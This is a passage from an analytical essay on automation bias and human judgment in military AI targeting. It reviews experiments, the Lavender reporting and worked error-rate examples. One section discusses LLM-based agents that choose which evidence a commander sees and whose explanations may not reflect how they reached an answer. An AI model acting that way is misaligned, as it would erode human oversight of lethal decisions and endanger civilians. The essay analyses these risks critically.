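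A better test would start with cases where the truth is known for certain. The organisers could hire actors to play fighters, farmers, wounded men and men trying to surrender. They could add real incidents that outside investigators had resolved, including some in which the crew held fire. The places and seasons should be new to the machine's developers. A separate team should try to deceive both the human crews and the machine, and should be free to change its tricks between rounds.

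The soldiers and the machine would then get the same pictures, the same intelligence and the same time. Each could attack, hold fire or ask for another look. The soldiers should be people an army would actually send, properly trained in the law, and some should have gone a night without sleep. It would help to add a group of soldiers who could see the machine's advice, since armies mostly use such software that way now.

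The organisers could score recognition against the facts. For legal judgment, they could ask military lawyers from several countries to assess each decision without knowing whether a person or a machine had made it. If the lawyers disagreed about whether some harm was excessive, the organisers should report the disagreement and count neither answer as wrong. To prevent the machine from winning through caution alone, they should set its attack threshold so that it missed as many real threats as the soldiers did, then compare mistaken attacks.

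The test would have to be large because soldiers mistakenly attack only a small share of the civilians they see. Suppose soldiers attack 2 per cent of the civilians they encounter in the test and the machine attacks 1 per cent. The organisers would need about 2,300 encounters for the soldiers and another 2,300 for the machine to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They should report the results separately for ships, vehicles and people on foot, because Maven's record gives no reason to expect success with one to carry over to another.

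Exercises can't reproduce the fear of dying, so an army that trusted their results should next run the machine alongside real crews without showing them its output, and let outsiders investigate the cases in which crew and machine disagreed. If the duty roster assigned crews to incidents more or less at random, and some crews fired more readily than others, researchers could also apply the method that Kleinberg and colleagues used with strict and lenient judges. They would need the army's video and files, which armies rarely let outsiders see. The Pentagon, for example, classified the inspector general's full report on Kabul even after publicly admitting that the strike was a mistake.

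## What happens to human judgment when a machine gives advice

Armies mostly use targeting software to advise people, so the usual compromise between human and machine judgment is that the software proposes a target and a person approves or rejects it. This seems to satisfy each of the four views in part. Someone can answer for the attack, a human being decides whether to attack the person targeted, that human being can still refuse, and the army benefits from the software's accuracy. But all this depends on the officer being willing and able to reject a target the software has proposed. Automation bias, or undue deference to a machine, makes that doubtful. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita 2024) warns that it can erode a person's ability to control a system he is formally in charge of.

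During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) trace the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of relying on its automatic settings.

People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a machine they have reason to trust, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the Vincennes as an example and says that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner. This overstates what Aegis did, because it could not tell one type of aircraft from another.

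### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had 135 students play the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, a student saw eight aerial pictures of buildings, each for about two-thirds of a second. Four were marked as enemy and four as civilian. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and the student had to say which mark it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the student answered again, then either fired a missile or withdrew. The robot had told the students beforehand that it could make mistakes, but they did not know that its opinions were random and would contradict half of their answers, right or wrong.

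A second experiment repeated the task online with a larger and more varied group.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 people in the United States |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions to kill or withdraw reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
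| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, people reversed 67.9 per cent of their identifications when a talking humanoid disagreed, and 65.1 per cent when a plain machine disagreed in a text box. They still used some judgment of their own. They were more likely to keep their first answer when it was right, and more reluctant to change an identification from civilian to enemy than the reverse.

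Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military procedures. Participants had to remember a mark and could not check their answer once it had disappeared, whereas an analyst can enlarge the picture or ask for another pass. The participants were not soldiers, and they never learned whether they had been right. The robot also repeated its assessment just before the decision to fire, so anyone who disagreed had to resist it twice. Every adviser was a machine, so the experiments do not show that people defer more to a robot than to an equally confident human.

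### When it makes sense to defer

The participants in the second experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and someone who believes that has good reason to switch. Suppose that a person is right with probability *h*, that a machine is right with probability *m*, and that their mistakes are independent. If they disagree about whether a target is an enemy or a civilian, one of them must be right. The probability that it is the person is:

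*h* × (1 − *m*) / (*h* × (1 − *m*) + *m* × (1 − *h*))

When a person and a machine disagree, the person is more likely to be right only if they are more accurate than the machine. A person who is right 72 per cent of the time should ignore a machine that guesses. But if the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, the person will be right only about 22 per cent of the time when they disagree, and should usually give way. The participants' mistake was to trust a machine when nobody had given them evidence of its accuracy.

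This is a serious problem for the compromise. If the machine is less accurate than the officer, he has to resist its advice, which people seem to find hard. If it is more accurate, most of his objections will be mistakes, and a sensible officer will approve nearly everything it recommends. Requiring his approval can still improve accuracy if he has information that the machine lacks.

In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required people to decide between options, as an approving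 officer does. The experiments were published between 2020 and 2023 and mostly involved civilian tasks, so the averages may not hold for today's software or for war. But they suggest that a human check improves accuracy most where people are still the better judges, and that an army cannot assume a person and a machine together will be more accurate than the better of them alone.

An accurate machine may also make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has approved 500 correct proposals will probably not examine the next one closely.

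Horowitz and Kahn studied 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to learn who is most likely to follow advice. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or enemy. They then received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They were told either that the adviser had been tested extensively or that testing was still under way. The advice was correct or incorrect at random.

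People changed their answers in 23 per cent of cases, but this figure is not comparable with Holbrook's because it includes cases in which the adviser agreed with them. After advice from an AI, the probability of switching was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those with some background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. However, they measured how often people switched, and switching to a correct answer is not an error. Participants got an average of 2.65 answers out of 5 right in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to want help.

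### Advice about whose lives to save

An approving officer may also have to make moral judgments. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied 62 American military cadets who had worked with an adviser for three months in a simulated command centre. The researchers randomly assigned 41 cadets to a robot and 21 to a human. Both kinds of adviser did the same work, such as gathering intelligence and validating targets.

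The cadets then chose among five outcomes of an imaginary war. These ranged from all the soldiers and no civilians dying, with about 6 million deaths, to all the civilians and no soldiers dying, with about 4 million deaths. Each cadet chose first without advice, again after the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, and a third time after the same adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths.

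After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their choice, including 20 of the 41 advised by a robot and 10 of the 21 advised by a human. Of those 30, 28 changed again after the opposite recommendation, and 16 ended with their original choice. The robot was apparently about as persuasive as the human, although the groups were too small to rule out a difference of 20 percentage points.

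Every cadet received advice, so the study cannot show how many would have changed their minds just because someone asked them the same question again. Some may also have guessed that the researchers expected a change. The advice probably had some effect, since every cadet who moved after the second recommendation moved towards protecting civilians. But reading the same advice on paper might have had as much effect. To find out, researchers would need one group that answered three times without advice and another that read the recommendations without an adviser.

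Changing one's mind after hearing a reason is often good judgment. Many cadets gave reasons of their own, and some accepted only part of the advice. One wanted fewer deaths overall, but wrote that killing only civilians "would make me a monster". Several cadets advised by a robot said they did not trust a computer's morals. Still, the same people moved readily in both directions, which is worrying. Whoever decides what the software recommends could influence the choices of hundreds of officers while each believes the choice is his own. This influence could also favour restraint, since about a third of the cadets ended up more protective of civilians than when they started.

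Adriana Salatino and colleagues (2025) studied how responsible people feel when a machine advises them. Cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack when civilians might be harmed. They made these decisions without AI, with an AI that favoured attacking, and with one that favoured caution. In the difficult cases, their decisions leaned towards whatever the AI favoured, and they reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI. But an indirect measure suggested that their sense of causing the outcome was stronger in the morally difficult cases. An officer who feels that a decision is partly the machine's is no less responsible for it, but may take less care over it.

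### Lavender in Gaza

These experiments gave people one case at a time and some freedom to disagree. Israeli officers in Gaza had much less freedom, according to a report by the journalist Yuval Abraham published in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and Local Call. He interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. They said that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people. After staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent correct, the army allowed officers to use the lists widely. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man, and added nothing except a stamp of approval.

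The claimed error rate of 10 per cent therefore refers to people on the list. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were there by mistake. The check was also unlikely to find them, because most people whom such a system wrongly marks as fighters will be men.

At 20 seconds a name, one officer working 40 hours a week could have approved all 37,000 names in about five weeks. Fifty officers working the same hours could have spent an hour on each name and finished in a little over four months. If the officers described the checks correctly, keeping them short was a choice about speed and staff.

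The army denied this account. It said that it used no AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Later findings support parts of both accounts. Human Rights Watch concluded in September 2024 that the army's digital tools appeared to rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order at the start of the war had let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike on ordinary fighters. Kahn and colleagues, citing reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin of the Washington Post, think the early claim that officers had only seconds to decide was probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. One of them, Michael Horowitz, is a former Pentagon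 official (Defense One, 2026), but that doesn't show whether they are right. The approval records could settle the matter, but no outside investigator has published them.

Both versions leave people responsible. Radeljić (2026), in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, argues that such systems divide responsibility among engineers, data specialists, officers and politicians until nobody is fully responsible for the act, and that a state can then blame civilian deaths on an algorithm's errors. He starts from the charge that Israel committed genocide, which Israel rejects. His warning about excuses is reasonable, but the reported facts point to decisions by particular people. If commanders accepted a 10 per cent error rate and a limit of 20 civilian deaths, they can be held responsible for both decisions.

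Machine advice weakens mercy more than accountability. In 20 seconds an officer can check a target's name and sex, but he is unlikely to learn anything that might move him to spare the man. One officer told the Guardian that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a grieving soldier, since everyone there had lost people on 7 October. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." His account is close to both Arkin's hope that machines would be free of rage and Renic and Schwarz's fear that killing would become routine.

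### The moral crumple zone

An officer who approves targets this quickly may still take the blame when one turns out to be wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls his position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure despite having little control over the system, and this protects the system and the organisation behind it.

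One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but an indicator in the control room showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators thought the valve was closed, and their actions made the accident worse. Many people blamed them, although the designers had given them a misleading indicator.

The idea differs from a responsibility gap because people do hold someone responsible, but they pick the wrong person or blame him too much. If the letter of censure over the Vincennes had stood, the officer who received it might have been an example. But armed forces often protect their own people from blame. The approving officer is also sometimes at fault, for instance if he had time to look and did not bother.

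Whether it is fair to blame him depends partly on whether he could have seen the error coming. *Who is controlling whom?* (Christen, Burri and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people watched the start of a simulated moon landing and predicted whether it would succeed. They were right 68 per cent of the time when a human expert was flying and 58 per cent when an AI was, but they did not notice the difference. An officer may have the same difficulty with a targeting system, and Christen and colleagues fear that people in his position will become "moral scapegoats".

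### Judgments made before anyone asks for approval

More time would help the officer only if he could see what matters. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues that newer software may already have made the important judgments before it requests his input. Davidovic is concerned with agents built on large language models. Such an agent takes a goal in ordinary language, breaks it into tasks, uses other tools to carry them out and chooses its next step based on the results.

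She imagines a commander who says that there may be a hostage in one of several trucks and asks the agent to find out which. It would work roughly like this:

1. It interprets the request and divides it into smaller tasks.
2. It chooses which cameras, radars and reports to use, and may send a drone for a better view.
3. When the sources conflict, it decides which to believe, partly from its memory of earlier cases.
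4. It decides when it has enough evidence, and whether to ask a person for help before then.
5. It gives the commander an answer with selected evidence.

In an older system, programmers specified in advance when it would alert someone. Here the model interprets the conditions for an alert. The commander still makes the final decision, but only about what the agent shows him.

Davidovic compares him to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer told her about his gun and left out his alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the man was wrongly charged mainly because of what the officer chose to leave out. Davidovic argues that human judgment counts only if it at least partly explains why this target was struck and not another. A signature at the end doesn't meet that condition, and neither does the work of engineers who tested the agent months earlier. She doubts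 that people could supervise an agent in real time without using another AI.

Much of this was already true of human staffs. Commanders have never been able to read all the raw intelligence themselves, and the captain of the Vincennes also relied on what others told him. But a captain can ask a sailor why he thinks the aircraft is descending, and an inquiry can question the sailor afterwards. An agent can produce an explanation too, but the explanation may not accurately describe how it reached its answer. Still, Davidovic goes too far in calling human judgment ineffectual for almost any purpose. The prosecutor could have asked whether the man had an alibi, and a commander who knows what to ask for still affects the result. He can also refuse to attack even if the agent's facts are right.

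Her argument is conceptual, and she reports no test of such an agent. She says it is unclear how far armies have progressed with these agents. She bases the task on Anduril's Lattice, an American system that combines data from thousands of sensors, but she knows of no public evidence that it runs on a language model. Still, in January 2026 an American military strategy called for AI agents to support battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

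If she is right, automation bias is only part of the problem. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* identifies people's over-reliance on machines as the main danger. Training might reduce that over-reliance, but even an alert and sceptical officer cannot weigh a report that the agent left out.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest remedy is to make people judge for themselves before they see the machine's advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021 with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide first, some had to wait for the advice, and some saw it only if they asked. Together these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than the AI's explanations did, but they did not eliminate it, and people tended to dislike the designs that helped them most.

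Holbrook and colleagues suggest trying similar measures in decisions about killing. But their participants gave a first answer before the robot spoke and still reversed most of the answers it disagreed with. A first judgment gives people something to defend and leaves a record of what they thought. Giving one probably helps more when people can recheck the evidence to see who is right, which nobody could do in the drone task. According to a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, the most effective designs encourage people to question the machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

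Christen and colleagues propose a larger change, in which the person chooses the target and the machine intervenes only if it detects stress or a clear mistake. This would tie the decision more closely to the person responsible for it. They have not tested the proposal, and Holbrook's results suggest that many people would defer to the machine when it intervened. An army could reduce this danger by letting the machine warn against attacks but never against a decision to hold fire. The army would then miss some targets because of the machine's errors, but those errors would not push an officer into killing someone he had meant to spare.

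Armies' preferred remedy is training, and the best evidence for it comes from West Point, the US Army's academy. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets the same aircraft test that Horowitz and Kahn had used, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers after advice in 6.5 per cent of cases and the civilians in 11.6 per cent. (The article's summary tables give 14 and 23 per cent, which is a similar ratio.) The cadets switched more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of cases) than when it was described as still being tested (4.6 per cent). The description made almost no difference to the civilians.

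Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that military education helps, though they admit they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that the cadets needed advice less. In the practice rounds, they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. The civilians had also taken the test three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets' trust depended on a label, which in this experiment had nothing to do with whether the advice was right. In an army, such trust is only as reliable as the testing behind the label. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the military as a whole, but that it shows what training could achieve.

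None of these tests measured what an officer does after months of approving targets. An army could find out by borrowing a method from airport security, where software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags to see whether screeners notice them. The army could add people it knows to be civilians to an officer's list of proposed targets, with a safeguard to prevent any attack on them, and count how many he approves. If he approved nearly all of them, his superiors would know that his review was doing little to protect civilians.

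## Weighing fewer mistaken deaths against human decision

Suppose careful tests show that a machine makes fewer mistaken attacks than trained soldiers and misses no more real threats. An army with such a machine still has to decide how much it matters that a person chooses whether to attack.

### How much human decision could count for

Some people give human decision no weight in itself and want a person to decide only where that leads to better results. Others see it as a reason to keep a person in charge, but one that saving enough lives can outweigh. Leveringhaus takes this view when he says that the loss of human agency raises the standard of justification for autonomous weapons. A third group holds that no number of saved lives can justify giving up human decision. Arguments from dignity tend to lead to this third view because, as Leveringhaus notes, under moral theories that consider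 more than results, no one may trade dignity for a better overall outcome.

Two imaginary cases separate these positions. In the first, soldier and machine make equally many mistakes, cost the same, put the same number of troops in danger and have the same later effects. Someone who gives human decision no weight in itself has no reason to prefer either, so anyone who still prefers the soldier thinks human decision matters for its own sake. All the results have to be equal because someone who cares only about results might otherwise prefer soldiers for, say, their ability to refuse a criminal order.

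In the other case, soldiers would kill 10,000 civilians by mistake over a whole war and machines would kill ten. Someone who regards human decision as an absolute limit will still reject the machines, but someone who gives it limited weight will now choose them, unless that weight is very great. A person who would reject the machines at 10,000 deaths but accept them at a million still gives human decision limited weight.

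An experiment in *Algorithmic Aversion?* came close to testing public opinion on this trade-off. In June 2022, 999 American adults read about a UN-mandated force preparing to strike a suspected Boko Haram training camp in a Nigerian village. They chose between a drone with a remote pilot and an autonomous one. Of those told nothing about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents, 7 per cent chose the autonomous drone. The odds of choosing it were twice as high among people told that the risks were equal, and ten times higher than that among people told that the piloted drone was slightly riskier. These odds imply that roughly 13 per cent chose the autonomous drone when the risks were equal and about 60 per cent when it was slightly safer. A larger safety advantage made no clear further difference.

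Most participants therefore behaved as if human decision had only a little weight. Some may have doubted the figures they were given. A separate group of 300, who received no figures, put the risk of misidentification at about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. But people in that group who thought the risks were about equal still tended to prefer the pilot. The third or so of participants who rejected the autonomous drone even when it was much safer may reject it however safe it is, or may have wanted a bigger advantage than the experiment offered. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China respond to information about such risks in similar ways. These findings do not settle how much weight human decision deserves.

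### A checkpoint with invented figures

In an invented example, a thousand cars reach a checkpoint, and ten carry attackers. A soldier and a machine each recognise 90 per cent of the attackers. The soldier wrongly fires on 2 per cent of the 990 harmless cars, and the machine on 0.8 per cent. The machine is the better judge, not merely the more cautious one, because it catches as many attackers as the soldier does.

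| Who decides | Harmless cars attacked | Attackers stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier alone | 19.8 | 90% |
| Machine alone | 7.9 | 90% |
| Both must agree, and their errors are independent | 0.16 | 81% |
| Both must agree, but the soldier gives way in 60% of disagreements | 4.8 | 86% |

The third row is low because the soldier is wrong about one harmless car in 50 and the machine about one in 125, so if their errors are independent, both are wrong about only one in 6,250. They also have to agree about each real attacker, which they do 81 per cent of the time.

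In the last row, whether the soldier gives way matters only when the machine recommends an attack and he disagrees. If he wants to fire and the machine recommends against it, there is no attack. A soldier who gives way 60 per cent of the time, close to the rate Holbrook and colleagues measured in their drone experiments, brings the joint decision closer to the machine's alone. Requiring his agreement then prevents about three of the machine's eight mistaken attacks, instead of nearly all of them.

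It is generous to assume that the soldier's errors are independent of the machine's, since a family car riding low under a heavy load could look like a car bomb to both. If the soldier also misjudges half the harmless cars that the machine misjudges, they will attack about four harmless cars even if he never defers to the machine, 25 times as many as in the third row.

If the army must choose between the soldier alone and the machine alone, the machine attacks about 12 fewer harmless cars than the soldier and lets through no more attackers. People who give human decision limited weight have to say whether it is worth 12 mistaken attacks. The machine would decide about 17 attacks, eight on harmless cars and nine on attackers. If a machine's decision wrongs each target in some further way, each of those 17 wrongs would have to be, on average, about 70 per cent as bad as a mistaken attack to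 outweigh the 12 mistaken attacks avoided. Few people would put the figure so high. People might put more weight on what human decision does for an army or a society as a whole, but that is harder to compare with a number of cars.

### When mercy would save more people than accuracy

Someone who gives human decision no weight in itself may still value mercy because it keeps people alive. But at this checkpoint, mercy cannot make up for the soldier's mistakes. He recognises nine attackers, so even if he spared them all, he would spare fewer cars than the 12 harmless ones the machine saves. Mercy would compare much worse if we also counted the people those attackers might go on to kill.

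The result changes with the mix of people present. Suppose the soldier and the machine now face 990 enemy conscripts, all lawful targets, and ten civilians, with the same rates as before. The soldier would mistakenly attack 0.2 civilians on average and the machine 0.08, so the machine would save about an eighth of a life. The soldier recognises 891 of the conscripts. If he spares 1 per cent of them, about nine people live, more than 70 times as many as the machine's accuracy saves.

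More generally, let *L* be the number of lawful targets, *C* the number of civilians, *d* the share of lawful targets whom the soldier recognises, and *s* the share of those whom he spares. If the soldier wrongly attacks a share *h* of the civilians and the machine a share *m*, mercy saves more lives than accuracy when:

*s* × *d* × *L* > (*h* − *m*) × *C*

With these figures, sparing 1 per cent is enough once there are more than four lawful targets for every three civilians. Accuracy protects civilians and mercy protects lawful targets, so the balance depends on how many of each are present. Sparrow expects the machines to be most reliable against submarines, aircraft and artillery, partly because few civilians are nearby. This is awkward for the machines' supporters, because better accuracy can save few lives there. Mercy may be rare there too, since a submarine's crew never sees the men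 in the other submarine.

The calculation leaves out the harm that spared people may later do. If each of the nine conscripts later killed one person, mercy would save nobody on balance. The calculation also counts a conscript's life as equal to a civilian's. Nobody has measured how often soldiers spare lawful targets they have recognised. Even if the lives saved outnumber the lives lost, that is a reason to kill fewer conscripts, which an army could also do by ordering its machines to hold fire more often. Preferring the soldier's mercy to such an order requires a further reason, such as his ability to notice something his commanders did not foresee.

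### What an error rate hides

A low error rate does not limit how often an army attacks, and machines that cost little and put no soldiers at risk may tempt it to open more checkpoints. If it ran two and a half times as many, the number of cars the machines wrongly attacked would rise from 7.9 to 19.8, as many as the soldiers wrongly attacked at the original checkpoints. The machines would also stop two and a half times as many attackers if the new roads were as dangerous as the old ones, but if attackers hardly ever used the new roads, the extra checkpoints would mostly add mistakes.

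Leveringhaus mentions the hypothesis that precision weapons have already had such an effect, because armies that trust them use them in crowded places where accidents are bound to happen. He also expects autonomous weapons to encourage small, covert attacks that escape public scrutiny. Sparrow thinks weapons that put none of their owner's troops in danger make war itself more likely, though he admits that this applies equally to remotely piloted drones. Leveringhaus is more cautious about whether weapons make war more likely, because nobody can know how history would have gone without a particular weapon, and an increase in wars would not show whether the additional ones were just. An army could in principle avoid the problem by limiting how often it attacks, but it would have to keep to that limit even when another attack seemed easy and useful.

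A machine's errors may also come all at once. A soldier who misunderstands his instructions endangers people at one checkpoint, but a fault in shared software endangers people at every checkpoint that uses it. *Algorithmic Aversion?* warns that automated systems can keep repeating a mistake for a long time because they lack the awareness of their surroundings that might lead them to stop. An average error rate can conceal such a failure. If a machine wrongly attacks 0.5 per cent of harmless cars on 99 days and, because of a faulty update, about 30 per cent on the hundredth, its average error rate is 0.8 per cent. On the hundredth day, it would attack about 300 of the 990 harmless cars at each checkpoint unless someone switched it off.

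A single mistake may not show that the machine is failing. Simpson and Müller point out that if one patient hallucinates after taking the malaria drug Mefloquine, this doesn't show that the drug is less safe than it should be, because that depends on how many other patients hallucinate. Similarly, an officer who learns that the machine has destroyed one harmless family's car cannot tell whether this was one of the eight mistakes he had to expect or the start of a disaster. Shared software has an advantage here, because engineers who find a fault can correct every machine overnight, while an army has to retrain its soldiers. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* objects that critics of these weapons treat reliability as a simple measure. Supporters who cite one average make the same mistake, because an army also needs to know how bad the worst day could be.

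An error rate also depends on which errors people count. The 0.8 per cent covers mistakes about civilians but not about fighters who are out of action. Sparrow points out that it may be very hard for a computer to tell an unconscious, badly wounded soldier from one lying in ambush. A ship that has lost its guns, or whose whole crew is struggling to keep it afloat, may look the same on radar as a working warship. Suppose that 30 of the 990 conscripts were wounded and helpless and the machine attacked half of them. It would kill 15 people unlawfully, but its error rate for civilians would not change. A soldier who recognised most of the wounded would be the better judge despite making more mistakes about civilians.

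Finally, the error rate does not show who bears the danger. If soldiers guard the checkpoint, a bomber may set off his bomb there and kill them. If only a machine guards it, he has more reason to drive on to a market. The army then loses nobody and the error rate stays the same, but more civilians die. In 2005 the Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin defended tactics that reduce the danger to soldiers but increase it for civilians on the other side. Simpson and Müller reject this. Their test of fair risk covers all the danger that a force poses to civilians, so an army cannot pass it with a low error rate alone.

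### Letting either one stop an attack

There were far fewer mistakes at the imaginary checkpoint when the soldier and the machine both had to agree to an attack than when either decided alone. This arrangement lets either of them stop an attack. It also keeps a person in the decision and lets the machine catch some of the soldier's errors and crimes.

Galliott and Scholz propose something similar called "MinAI", a minimal kind of artificial intelligence that would avert attacks on protected symbols, protected sites and people who signal surrender. A missile with this software might turn away from a building marked with a red cross even though a soldier had aimed at it. An enemy could exploit this by painting red crosses on ammunition trucks. Galliott and Scholz discuss such tricks and still think that armies have a moral duty to adopt the software. Painting the trucks would be a war crime,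 but it might work. If an army let its soldiers override the machine to prevent this, they could also override it when the red cross was genuine.

The main drawback of the joint decision is that it misses more threats. Compared with the machine alone, it spares nearly eight more harmless cars but lets through almost one more attacker. That is an improvement only if a missed attacker does less than about nine times as much harm as a mistaken attack. If each harmless car holds two people and each attacker who gets through kills 20, the army kills 15 to 16 fewer people but attackers kill 18 more, so total deaths do not fall. One could still prefer the joint decision, because the army itself would have killed the people who are spared, and most people think it worse to kill someone than to fail to prevent a killing.

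Requiring a person to confirm each attack also takes time. A car approaching at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres a second, so it comes about 42 metres closer while a soldier takes three seconds to confirm. Sparrow notes that much of the military value of autonomous weapons comes from deciding faster than people and working where contact with a human operator is unreliable. A weapon that needs permission loses both advantages, and an enemy can prevent every attack by jamming its radio. An army could waive the human veto for incoming missiles, which carry nobody, provided it could be sure they were missiles.

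Sparrow rejects the proposal that the machine consult a person only in doubtful cases, because recognising that a case is morally doubtful takes the same judgment as resolving it. An army that cannot trust the machine to resolve such cases therefore cannot trust it to identify them. His objection does not apply to a rule requiring a person to approve every attack.

Such a rule still achieves little if the person agrees to whatever the machine suggests, and whether he does depends partly on who goes first. If the machine proposes attacks, the soldier may defer to it, as he does in the table's last row. If the soldier has to propose them and the machine can only object, the figures should be closer to the third row, as long as he doesn't become careless because he expects the machine to catch his errors. Doubling his error rate to 4 per cent would raise the mistaken attacks only from 0.16 to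 0.32 if the errors stayed independent. But under this arrangement the machine could not point out attackers the soldier had overlooked, which is the main reason armies want such software.

### The best case for each weight

People who give human decision no weight in itself can point to the people in the 12 harmless cars at the checkpoint, who die so that a soldier can decide and who get nothing in return. Leveringhaus describes two traditions in the ethics of killing. One judges a killing by the killer's state of mind, and the other by whether the person killed had made himself liable to attack, for instance by posing an unjust threat. On the second approach, firing on a harmless driver wrongs him whether a soldier or a machine does it, so the army should choose whichever fires on fewer such drivers. This position can also account for everything the error rate leaves out, because additional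 attacks, shared faults and displaced bombs are all results. But its holders have to accept that nothing of value would be lost if machines with identical results replaced every soldier, which most of the Americans in the drone experiment seemed unwilling to believe.

Those who give human decision limited weight can reply that people make similar trade-offs elsewhere. A country might keep trial by jury even if a computer convicted slightly fewer innocent people, because citizens value being judged by other citizens. Juries that convicted ten times as many innocent people as the computer would be much harder to defend. People can see that some differences are acceptable and others are too large without setting an exact limit. But a government can adjust a vague limit to suit whichever weapon it already wants. The position would be more convincing if the government announced, before any test,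 how large an advantage would persuade it to use the machine.

Defenders of an absolute limit sometimes deny that it would lead to many deaths. An article published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that military strategy, not soldiers breaking the rules, causes most unlawful deaths, so armies could save many people by changing their strategy and still accept a total ban on autonomous weapons. That may be true, but an army could both change its strategy and use the machine. Under a ban, the soldier at the checkpoint would still attack 12 more harmless cars than the machine would.

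Sparrow argues instead that when innocent lives are at stake, the right standard is perfection. A soldier can always refrain from deliberately killing civilians, so we can demand that he never does it, whereas an army that sends out an imperfect machine plans on a certain number of wrongful deaths. This argument is persuasive about deliberate crimes but less so about mistakes, because a commander who posts soldiers at the checkpoint can also predict that they will fire on about 20 harmless cars.

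The limit also cannot rest on a claim that the machines are bound to kill indiscriminately, so the objection has to be to the means itself. *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), Sparrow's reply to Jenkins and Purves, observes that such claims usually ignore how much depends on where a weapon is used. Even anti-personnel mines can defend a fixed position from inside a marked and fenced area that civilians cannot enter.

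Nagel's essay offers a better defence of the limit. He held that an absolute prohibition forbids people to do something but does not require them to minimise how often it happens. I may not murder one person to stop someone else from murdering five. The checkpoint is different, because the same army would be responsible for the deaths either way. But a defender of the limit can answer that the soldier's extra mistakes are accidents, while handing the decision to a machine is a deliberate choice that wrongs everyone the machine attacks. Deliberate wrongs count as worse than accidents in both morality and law, even when the number of accidents was predictable.

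The defender can also refuse the choice between the soldier and the machine. If soldiers cannot run the checkpoint without firing on 20 harmless cars, the army could build barriers that force drivers to stop at a distance, or close the road. In many real cases this would be the best advice, whatever weight one gives to human decision. But sometimes the road has to stay open and there is no time to build barriers. The defender must then tell the people in the 12 cars that soldiers have to decide, even though they are more dangerous than the machine, because letting the machine decide would wrong whoever it attacked, including the men with the bombs.

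## What governments, armed forces and the public want people to decide

Governments argue about what a person must judge before a weapon kills, and how far in advance the person can make that judgment. They have rarely said how many mistaken deaths they would accept to keep a person making the decision.

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers to build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that "appropriate" has no fixed meaning and that judgment does not require manual control. A commander can exercise it by deciding where, when and why to use the weapon. The directive bans no type of weapon, but senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

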